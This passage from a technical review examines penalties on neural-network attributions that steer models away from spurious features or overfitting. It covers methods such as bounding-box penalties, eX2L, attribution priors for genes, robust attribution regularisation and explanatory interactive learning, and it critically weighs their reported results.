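Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i and dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from an all-zero baseline to the input, and its average along the line equals its value at the end. Integrated gradients then reduce to

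IG_i(x) = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i

which takes one backward pass.

Hesse and colleagues called the loss of accuracy from removing biases "surprisingly minor". But the scaling restricts what such a network can compute. For example, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the score of every label, so it can never change which label comes first. The baseline also has to be zero, which for photographs means a black image.

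Even exact integrated gradients may not reflect how much the network relies on each feature. For example, the bias-free network f = ReLU(5x₁ − 2x₂) − ReLU(5x₁ − 3x₂) has integrated gradients of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ at (1, 1), although setting either feature to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. If x₁ were the spurious feature, penalizing its attribution would not stop the network from using it.

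### Guidance from bounding boxes

A program can easily mark a patch of unusual colour, but people take a long time to outline every object in a photograph. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues tested whether boxes drawn around the objects would be enough. They compared four penalties on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. In the table, M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, A⁺ is the positive part of the attribution, and a hat marks attributions rescaled to a maximum of 1.

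| Penalty | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | − Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺ | Increases the share of positive attribution inside the box |
| L1 | average distance between M and Â⁺ | Spreads attribution evenly over the box and removes it outside |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | − Σ M·log Â⁺ / Σ M | Increases attribution inside the box only |
| Generalised 2017 penalty | Σ (1 − M)·Â² | Reduces attribution outside the box only |

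Rao and colleagues found that the Energy penalty gave the best balance between classification accuracy and the share of attribution inside the box, while L1 gave the best balance between accuracy and the attribution map's overlap with the box. Both results are partly circular, because each penalty did best on the score that most resembles its own formula.

Energy's handling of imprecise boxes is better evidence in its favor. A rectangle around a horse also contains a lot of grass, and L1 rewards the network for spreading attribution over the grass too. On test images with exact outlines, Energy concentrated more of the attribution within the box on the object than L1 did. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly affected Energy's results but made L1's much worse.

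Rao and colleagues also varied the layer at which they computed the attributions. Penalising attributions at the last convolutional layer improved localisation in every type of network they tried. Penalising them at the input worked well mainly for B-cos networks, whose design gives an exact contribution for each pixel. In one B-cos network, 71.7% of the positive attribution fell inside the boxes at an F1 of 79.4%. The best figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, and its F1 fell to 69.0%. In B-cos networks, penalising a middle layer improved the pixel-level maps about as much as penalising the input and made training 1.7 times as fast.

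Training with boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by only 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images gave results close to those with full annotation.

These results don't establish that the classifier improved. Some networks gained accuracy, including those without bias terms, whose F1 rose by up to 1.4 points, but accuracy generally fell as more of the attribution moved into the boxes. That fall is to be expected if people stand next to bicycles as often in the test photographs as in the training ones.

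The shifted test was Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images in which every training waterbird appears on a water background and every training landbird on a land background. In the test images, either kind of bird can appear on either background. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the L1 penalty raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 51.1%, and the Energy penalty raised it to 56.1%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Rao and colleagues then trained the network to classify the background instead, marking everything outside the box as relevant. Energy raised accuracy on the same group from 56.6% to 62.8%. A general regularizing effect of the penalty would not easily explain why it improved both tasks when the masks were reversed.

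### Separating the heat maps of two classifiers

Boxes and masks specify where the relevant features are. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, need only a label for the spurious feature in each image, such as "land" or "water". Their method trains two networks side by side. One predicts the class, the other predicts the spurious feature, and a penalty discourages their Grad-CAM heat maps from overlapping:

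ℓ(class) + λ_c · ℓ(spurious feature) + λ_sim · S(H_y, H_c)

H_y and H_c are the two heat maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and S measures their similarity. In the version that did best overall, S is the negative of the average absolute difference between the maps. During training, the method treats Grad-CAM's gradient weights as constants to avoid second derivatives, but it still takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

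The table gives worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO is an established method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss and has no attribution term. CMNIST is a two-class version of the coloured digits. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that change between training and test.

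| Test | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| CMNIST | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| CelebA | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% |

Most of eX2L's large gains over ordinary training are not due to the heat maps. eX2L and GroupDRO both draw equally from every group during training, while the ordinary networks were trained on the groups in their original, unbalanced proportions. When Medina and colleagues ran eX2L on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy on validation data was 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. They did not run balanced sampling without the penalty, which would have isolated the penalty's effect. The fairest available comparison is with GroupDRO, and its results are mixed, although eX2L has one large lead, on the hard version of Spawrious.

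That lead is not robust. It is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and it depends on the similarity measure. Of the five measures that Medina and colleagues tested fully, two gave higher accuracy than GroupDRO on this benchmark, one gave about the same, and the other two gave 46.1% and 38.0%. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the lead shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

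The method also assumes that networks whose heat maps don't overlap rely on different features, which isn't always true. If grass fills the background, one network can use the grass on the left and the other the grass on the right. The penalty adjusts both networks, so training can reduce the overlap by changing the second network's heat map while leaving the classifier as it was. On CMNIST, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so it is hard to see how separating regions could distinguish them.

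### Penalising regions by hiding them

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, measure directly how the prediction changes when part of the image disappears. They divide the image into 50 regions and score a set of regions S by

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S hidden)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. A high score means that S is enough to support the prediction and that the prediction suffers without it. A greedy search picks the region with the highest score, then keeps adding the region that raises F most. It stops after ten regions, or once the selected regions alone give a confidence above 0.8.

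If the first region lies outside the human mask, the penalty adds its score F to the loss. For each later region outside the mask, the penalty adds any increase in F that the region caused. There is no penalty for regions inside the mask or for background regions that the search never selects.

Reducing F for a patch of background means making the network less confident when it is given only that patch and more confident when the patch is hidden. In effect, the method trains the network on partly hidden images and uses the attribution to choose which parts to hide. It needs no second derivatives, and its score reflects the network's reliance on a region more closely than a gradient does, although partly hidden images are still unlike the training data. The search takes a lot of computation, since a plain greedy search for ten regions out of 50 would evaluate up to 455 sets, with two altered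 images for each. Chen and colleagues can use faster variants, and they apply the penalty only at every tenth training step, to images that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence.

They also included a control that most of this literature lacks, using the same masks for two kinds of data augmentation with no attribution term. One blanks out the background, and the other replaces it with the background of another photograph. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, with the better of the two augmentations in each row.

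| Dataset and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2017 gradient penalty | Better augmentation | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
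| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 73.1% |

The new penalty beat the 2017 gradient penalty in every row, though by less than half a point in three of them. Augmentation beat the new penalty in three of the six rows. The largest gain over fine-tuning was nearly 15 points, for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, but every method that used the masks achieved a similar gain, so this result is weak evidence for the value of attributions. The strongest evidence for the new penalty is from ImageNet-S, where it beat the better augmentation method by more than 2 points with both ViT and ResNet-101. All these figures are from ordinary validation images, and Chen and colleagues state that their results do not establish robustness to a shift in the data.

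They also applied the method to an agent that operates Android phones by choosing where to tap on a screenshot, with the target button as the mask. Ordinary fine-tuning hit the button in 84.6% of test tasks, augmentation with the same button boxes in 86.2%, reinforcement learning with a reward for hitting the button in 87.7%, and the attribution penalty in 89.2%. They trained each method only once. The percentages match 55, 56, 57 and 58 hits out of 65, so the penalty probably beat reinforcement learning by one task.

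## Attribution penalties against overfitting

To reduce overfitting, researchers have tried penalties that encode a general preference about attributions, because they can't mark the chance patterns in a small or noisy sample in advance, as they could a known spurious feature.

### When every feature is marked

If the mask of the 2017 gradient penalty marks every feature of every input, what remains is essentially

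λ Σ_i (∂f(x)/∂x_i)²

If each feature receives small independent noise δ_i of variance σ², the output changes by about Σ δ_i · ∂f/∂x_i, and the average square of this change is σ² Σ (∂f/∂x_i)². Shrinking all the gradients therefore makes the output less sensitive to input noise. It also makes the fitted function smoother, which helps when training examples are few, because the output of a network that fits the noise in fifty patients has to change steeply between similar patients.

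In a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, the attribution of each feature is the derivative with respect to it, which equals the weight w_i. The penalty therefore becomes λ Σ w_i², which is identical to weight decay.

A fair test of an attribution penalty compares it with weight decay and a plain gradient penalty, and preferably also with dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. All three constrain a network without using any information about which features should matter.

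### Smooth attributions for images

In 2019, Erion and colleagues introduced attribution priors, which encode beliefs about a model's attributions. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, where minimising squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters given the data and a prior belief. Weight decay, for example, corresponds to the belief that the weights are normally distributed around zero. A doctor or a biologist may find it easier to formulate a belief about attributions than about millions of weights.

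Their prior for images holds that neighbouring pixels should affect the output similarly. With φ_ij as the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty adds up, over all training images,

Σ_ij |φ_(i+1),j − φ_ij| + |φ_i,(j+1) − φ_ij|

A network could make this sum tiny by scaling down all its attributions without changing any prediction. Erion and colleagues prevented this by first dividing each attribution map by its standard deviation.

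On MNIST digits, the penalty left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.52% compared with 99.55% without it. When the researchers set 10% of the test pixels to black or white at random, the ordinary network's accuracy fell below 50%, while the penalised network's stayed above 90%. In a later version of the paper, they also applied the same smoothness penalty to plain input gradients. This did about as well on MNIST, so the robustness to noise didn't depend on using expected gradients.

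On larger image collections the penalty reduced accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5% at a cautious setting of λ, and robustness to noise improved only a little, whether the penalty used expected gradients or plain gradients. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass of fine-tuning, and to 67.4% after a further quarter of a pass with λ doubled. None of these experiments showed less overfitting in the usual sense of lower error on new images of the same kind. The researchers also did not compare the smoothness penalty with weight decay or dropout. Training on noisy copies of the images would be a simpler way to make a network robust to noise.

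### Similar attributions for linked genes

The second prior concerns genes. Biologists have networks that record which genes interact, with a weight W_ij for the strength or probability of each link. The penalty is

Σ_ij W_ij (φ̄_i − φ̄_j)²

where φ̄_i is the average size of gene i's attribution over all samples. It pushes linked genes towards equal importance. The reason to expect better predictions is that an ordinary network may pick one gene out of a group that rises and falls together, and so take on all the measurement noise of that gene. If four genes carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has half the noise of any one of them.

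Erion and colleagues tested this on acute myeloid leukaemia, using a patient's gene activity to predict how much of a drug kills half of the tumour cells. The dataset had 30,816 samples, each pairing one of only 218 patients with one of only 145 drugs. They kept each patient's samples together when they split the data, so the test measured prediction for new patients. They first trained an ordinary network with early stopping and an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values), then fine-tuned it for five passes with the attribution penalty.

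The penalised networks explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the ordinary ones, with p = 0.002 over ten trainings of each. Several controls make this result more informative than most:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra passes without the attribution penalty | No significant difference from the ordinary network (p = 0.76) |
| Randomised gene network with as many links | No significant difference from the ordinary network (p = 0.23) |
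| Same penalty on plain input gradients | No significant improvement on the ordinary network |
| Graph convolutional network, which has the gene links built in | Worse than the attribution penalty (p = 0.004) |

The baseline already had a tuned weight penalty, so general regularisation is unlikely to explain the gain. The randomised network failed, which suggests that the biological information mattered. There was no comparison with dropout in the same network. The p-values describe only variation between training runs. The test set held only about 44 patients, so a different choice of patients might have given a smaller or larger gain.

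The researchers also cite the attributions themselves as support. The most important genes of the penalised network belonged to about 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because genes in a pathway tend to interact. A penalty that spreads importance between interacting genes will therefore highlight whole pathways whether or not it improves the predictions.

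### A few important features

For small samples, the most natural preference is for a model that uses few features. The usual tool is an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero, but the penalty is also lower when the weights are small. For example, a model with weight 1 on one of four features has an L1 penalty of 1, while a model with weight ⅛ on each of the four has a penalty of ½.

Erion and colleagues used the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For d features it is

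G = Σ_i Σ_j |φ̄_i − φ̄_j| / (2d Σ_i φ̄_i)

and the penalty is −2G, so that training makes the attributions more unequal. With four features, G is 0 when all the attributions are equal, 0.5 when two features share the total, and 0.75 when one feature has all of it. Multiplying every attribution by the same number leaves G unchanged, so shrinking them all gains nothing.

The test used a health survey of 13,000 patients with 35 variables, which became 118 features after the researchers split each categorical variable into one column per category. The task was to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later. They trained on only 100 patients, used another 100 to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested on the rest. They repeated this with 200 random samples and tested many alternatives the same way.

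The table gives the t-statistics for the Gini penalty's advantage in AUC. These measure how consistent the advantage was, but are a poor guide to its size. Dividing t by √200 gives the average advantage in standard deviations. The last column uses this average to estimate the share of samples, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

| Alternative | t | Samples in which the Gini penalty did better |
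|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 62% |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 | 79% |
| Weight decay | 13.1 | 82% |
| Gini penalty on input gradients | 15.1 | 86% |
| Dropout | 17.1 | 89% |
| L1 penalty on input gradients | 18.3 | 90% |
| No regularisation | 22.2 | 94% |

This is the best evidence that an attribution penalty can reduce overfitting more than general regularization does. The penalty beat weight decay, dropout and a gradient penalty, all tuned on the same validation patients. The Gini penalty on expected gradients also did better than either an L1 penalty on expected gradients or a Gini penalty on input gradients, so the attribution method and the measure of sparsity each contributed.

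But the closest competitor is an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which the Gini penalty would beat on only about six in ten samples of 100 patients. The experiment also covers only one dataset and compares only neural networks. It leaves out sparse logistic regression, which many statisticians would try first with 100 patients.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) proposes similar penalties on Shapley values during training. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. One penalty is meant to make these values sparse, and another to stop any single feature from becoming too important. The second aim is roughly the opposite of the Gini prior's, but it suits a system with many sensors, any of which an attacker might tamper with, so the right prior depends on the task.

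SHAP is the standard software method for estimating Shapley values. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, added two SHAP penalties to LightGBM, which builds a sequence of decision trees and is not a neural network. One penalty is the entropy of each example's attributions,

− Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is feature j's share of the total absolute attribution. It is lowest when one feature has everything. The other penalises differences in attributions between examples. Saadallah's stated aim is consistency between similar examples, but the formula averages over all pairs, similar or not. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so the second penalty reaches its minimum only when the model predicts the same value for everyone.

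On five regression datasets, the average error fell from 11.78 to 11.45, while the share of variance explained stayed at 0.83. On five classification datasets, F1 rose from 0.914 to 0.921. These differences are small and come without error bars. The average regression error also combines different units, so one dataset with large values could account for most of it. Saadallah compared the method with other tree models, but not with LightGBM under stronger standard regularisation; dropout and gradient penalties for neural networks don't apply directly to trees. The results don't establish that the SHAP penalties reduced overfitting.

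### Learning which features should matter

An expert still has to supply a gene network or a preference for sparsity. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019) proposed learning the preference from side information about each feature, such as how often a gene mutates or whether it regulates other genes. The researcher doesn't need to know which of these facts make a gene important.

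The method trains two models together. The first, f, makes the predictions. The second, g, takes the side information M about the features and predicts how important each one should be. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖φ(x) − g(M)‖₁

where φ(x) is the list of f's expected gradients for input x. Each step for f moves its attributions towards the importance that g predicts, and each step for g moves its predictions towards f's attributions. A gene with little evidence of its own can thereby gain importance because it resembles genes that already help to predict the outcome.

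The first test had two informative features, which placed each point on one of two interlocking half-circles, and between 50 and 1,000 noise features. With 200 training points, ordinary networks performed worse as noise features were added, while networks with the learned prior were far more robust. But the side information was each feature's mean and standard deviation, which probably made the noise features easy to tell from the informative ones, because they all had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

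The medical tests were harder. In one, models predicted the level of a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. In the other, they predicted the response of 217 leukaemia patients to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error over five splits of the data, with its standard error.

| Training | Alzheimer's | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
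| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Weight decay | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior, random side information | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior, real side information | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The learned prior had the lowest error in both tasks, but in the leukaemia task the L1 penalty alone achieved about two thirds of the learned prior's improvement over the ordinary network. In both tasks, the learned prior's advantage over L1 is smaller than the standard errors. A paired test might still show a reliable difference if all the methods used the same splits, but Weinberger and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not include dropout or a plain gradient penalty in the comparison.

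The random side information is a useful control. If M contains only noise, g cannot distinguish important genes from unimportant ones, so its best general prediction is close to the typical attribution, which is near zero when most genes hardly matter. The penalty then works roughly like an L1 penalty on the attributions. Replacing the noise with real information lowered the error by 0.15 and 0.13, which suggests that the information about genes helped. Giving the network the same information as extra inputs produced worse results than ordinary training.

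### Attributions that stay stable

A third approach asks that attributions change little when the input changes a little. Earlier work had shown that tiny alterations to an image can rearrange its heat map while the predicted label stays the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add a penalty for this to the loss:

ℓ(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here IG(x, x′) is the list of integrated gradients of the loss along the line from the original image x to an altered image x′. The maximum is over all images x′ within a small distance ε of x. Each training step first searches for the altered image that makes this term largest, then adjusts the network to reduce the term.

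Two older methods are special cases of the formula. If one adds up the attributions without taking absolute values, their sum is, by completeness, the change in the loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the objective then becomes the largest loss within distance ε. Minimising that loss is adversarial training, a standard defence against malicious alterations. Adversarial training gives weaker control over attributions, because contributions of +5 and −5 cancel out.

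If we keep the absolute values but estimate the integral from the gradient at x alone, each attribution becomes (x′_i − x_i) · ∂ℓ/∂x_i. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the maximum sum of the absolute attributions is ε Σ |∂ℓ/∂x_i|, which is a gradient penalty with every feature marked. Limiting the total squared change instead, and squaring the penalty, gives the sum of squared gradients. Robust attribution regularisation is therefore related to Drucker and LeCun's 1992 penalty, but it is more accurate and requires more computation.

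Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried a version that adds the attribution term to adversarial training. The table compares it with ordinary training on clean images and with adversarial training on attacked images. Overlap is the share of the most important pixels that stayed the same after an attack on the heat map.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, penalty | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, penalty | Overlap, adversarial training | Overlap, penalty |
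|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.3% | 92.5% | 88.2% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 85.4% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 95.7% | 83.2% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 82.4% | 41.9% | 47.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% |

The penalty made attributions more stable, as intended, but it lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets. It gave higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training only on the flowers dataset. The results show no sign of less overfitting on ordinary data, and the experiments did not compare the penalty with weight decay, dropout or a plain gradient penalty. Training also did not fully minimise the penalty. In the version without adversarial training, the attribution term on MNIST was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1.

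A recent variant replaces tiny alterations with visible ones, such as flipping or rotating a photograph. If a network recognises a motorcycle by its wheels, it should still use the wheels in the mirror image. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces this with a greedy region search like the one in *Where Not to Learn*. The search divides the image into 16 regions and adds them until the network's confidence reaches 0.7. The method then transforms the image and penalises the network whenever another region scores higher than the one corresponding to the region chosen at the same step in the original. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the search finds a small enough area.

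On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 82.58% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 82.15% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.51% with the best earlier attribution penalty. The gain was larger on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy there was 40.9%, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1% with the best earlier penalty. For two convolutional networks, accuracy on transformed images rose by an average of 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points.

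These gains are hard to credit to consistent attributions. Jiao and colleagues did not compare the method with stronger weight decay, dropout or a plain gradient penalty. They also trained it with a quarter of the learning rate used for its two closest competitors, and a lower learning rate may itself preserve accuracy on unusual images. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example, reduced accuracy on sketches from 35.4% to 29.3%, a loss that the new method avoided. With the penalty, the network also processes many partly hidden images during training, which could help as data augmentation does.

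One of their comparisons partly separates these effects. Removing the term that aligns the order of the regions, while still requiring the final set of regions to support the prediction, left clean accuracy at 82.2% but reduced accuracy on images with added noise from 53.1% to 45.5%. The ordering term therefore seems to help with noise, but it also requires many extra evaluations of partly hidden images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency either. The preprint still contains unfinished editing notes, including a reminder to verify the name of one metric, so its figures may change.

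## How spurious features are found, marked and removed

Most of the penalties against spurious features need a mask, and whoever supplies it has to know which features are spurious. In the experiments with grey squares and planted words, the researchers knew because they had added those features themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the feature and then mark it in enough examples. The evidence is mixed on whether attributions help people notice spurious features, as a heat map should when it highlights a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

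### Correcting the network's explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person reviews the network's attributions during training. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe it as a loop:

1. The program selects an example that it expects to be informative.
2. It shows the person the network's prediction and an attribution, computed with LIME or Grad-CAM.
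3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the attribution highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts.
4. The program adds this feedback to the training data, retrains the network and returns to the first step.

The marks can serve as a mask for the 2017 gradient penalty. Schramowski and colleagues also used them to make counterexamples, copies of the input with the same label but random values in the marked parts. A linear model shows why this works. If two copies differ only in feature j, by δ, and the model has to give both the same score, then w_j · δ = 0, so the weight w_j must be zero. Training on counterexamples needs no second derivatives and also works for models that have no gradients.

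On the clothing images with grey squares, a small network scored 48% on the shifted test set. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same score as with the gradient penalty. A program played the role of the person and marked every square correctly. So once someone knew about the squares, simple data augmentation worked as well as penalising attributions.

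The main experiment was on a leaf disease of sugar beet. Plant scientists cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which also records wavelengths beyond visible light. A convolutional network distinguished healthy from infected discs with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). This was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

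Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised healthy discs by the leaf but infected ones by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers used that one rule to make the masks for all the images and only simulated the rest of the interaction. They then retrained the network with the gradient penalty applied at the last convolutional layer.

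They had no test images free of the problem, so they overwrote the agar in the test images with a constant value.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Agar replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Agar replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The retrained network lost 4 points on the original images, as expected when a network stops using a useful clue. Its gain on images with replaced backgrounds depended heavily on the replacement. With an average background, the ordinary network still reached 81%, so it had also learned something about leaves, and retraining gained only 6 points. With the other replacement, the ordinary network fell to chance and retraining gained 32 points. But that replacement probably looks unlike any real background, so some of the 32 points may come from robustness to strange images.

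The correction worked less well on a second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs. This network still used the background at every setting the researchers tried.

The loop's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that marking explanations is slow and that nobody knows how many rounds a problem will need. Marking was quick in the sugar beet experiment because the expert could see at once that agar is not a symptom.

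A questionnaire with 106 participants also suggests that people notice bad explanations when they know what a good one looks like. The participants knew the correct rule for classifying some tiny images. They trusted a simulated model less when the highlighted pixels contradicted that rule, even though its predictions had become perfect.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user does not know what the spurious feature might be. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

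They then measured reliance directly by adding the planted feature to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the feature if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted feature, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature. They therefore knew what each network relied on before they examined any explanation.

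They tested three types of explanation:

- **Feature attributions.** These were input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the backward pass).
- **Concept activation.** A method called TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance, such as stripes.
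- **Training-point ranking.** This orders the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction.

They compared attribution heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network relies on tag: similarity to ideal map | Normal network: similarity to ideal map | Images without tag: similarity between the two networks' maps |
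|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network didn't use it. For the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the ideal map more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). So a user who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the network uses it.

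The last column represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to inspect images without one. No map can highlight a tag that isn't there, so the user could only notice a problem if the network's maps looked wrong in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions fail in this situation. Their scores support this less directly than the paper suggests, because for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But the user would need a normal network for comparison to notice that difference, and two separately trained networks may have different maps for harmless reasons.

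TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms. Neither TCAV nor the attributions reliably detected reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Ranking the training images helped only if the user already suspected the right feature and chose a test image that contained it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious feature.

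| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned about possible spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only the warned participants who saw TCAV results rejected the classifier. Some of the doubt was indiscriminate, since unwarned participants who saw training-point rankings gave the normal classifier a median of 3 too. The study covers only images and methods available by 2022, but any method that uses only the test image will miss a feature that the image doesn't contain.

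### Searching the training data

The training images contain the spurious feature, but nobody can inspect a hundred thousand heat maps to find it. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed grouping similar maps automatically, so that a person only needs to look at typical examples from each group. Schramowski and colleagues applied this kind of clustering to the heat maps from their sugar beet network. The maps fell into two groups, one for each predicted class, and those for infected discs concentrated on the agar.

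The method takes little compute, at one attribution per image, and the time a person spends reviewing depends on the number of groups. But the reviewer still has to recognise that a group looks wrong. The method also depends on the quality of the attribution maps, so it is unlikely to expose a blurred background that the maps don't show.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, start instead from a single test image that the network misclassifies and look for the parts of the training images that influenced the prediction:

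1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, once for the test image and once for each training image.
2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A positive score means that a training step on that image would also reduce the loss on the test image. A negative score means that it would increase it.
3. Differentiate this score with respect to the pixels of the training image, and average the result over noisy copies. The resulting map shows which pixels the score depends on.

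The main example is a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep photographs. The network then misclassified many sheep without a square as cows. For one such image, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The new method identified sheep with red squares as the most influential training images, and its maps highlighted the squares.

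They also tested the maps quantitatively on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and took one training step on the result. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps' advantage over random selection was no longer statistically significant once 70% of the pixels were kept.

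In another experiment, the researchers added a patch to a growing share of dog photographs. As the share rose, the network classified more ships with the patch as dogs. More of the attribution maps' highest-scoring pixels also fell inside the patch, so the maps roughly tracked how much the network relied on it.

The method needs a gradient for every training image, and the pixel maps require second derivatives. A bigger obstacle is the need for a suitable mistake to start from, such as a sheep without a red square. If new data come from the same source as the training data, such exceptions may be rare or absent. Bacha and George did not test whether people unaware of the square would find it this way.

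### Masks from a description in words

Programs can mark some spurious features, such as the coloured patches on skin photographs, but people have to draw the masks for the rest. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, can save people this work by locating an object from a written description.

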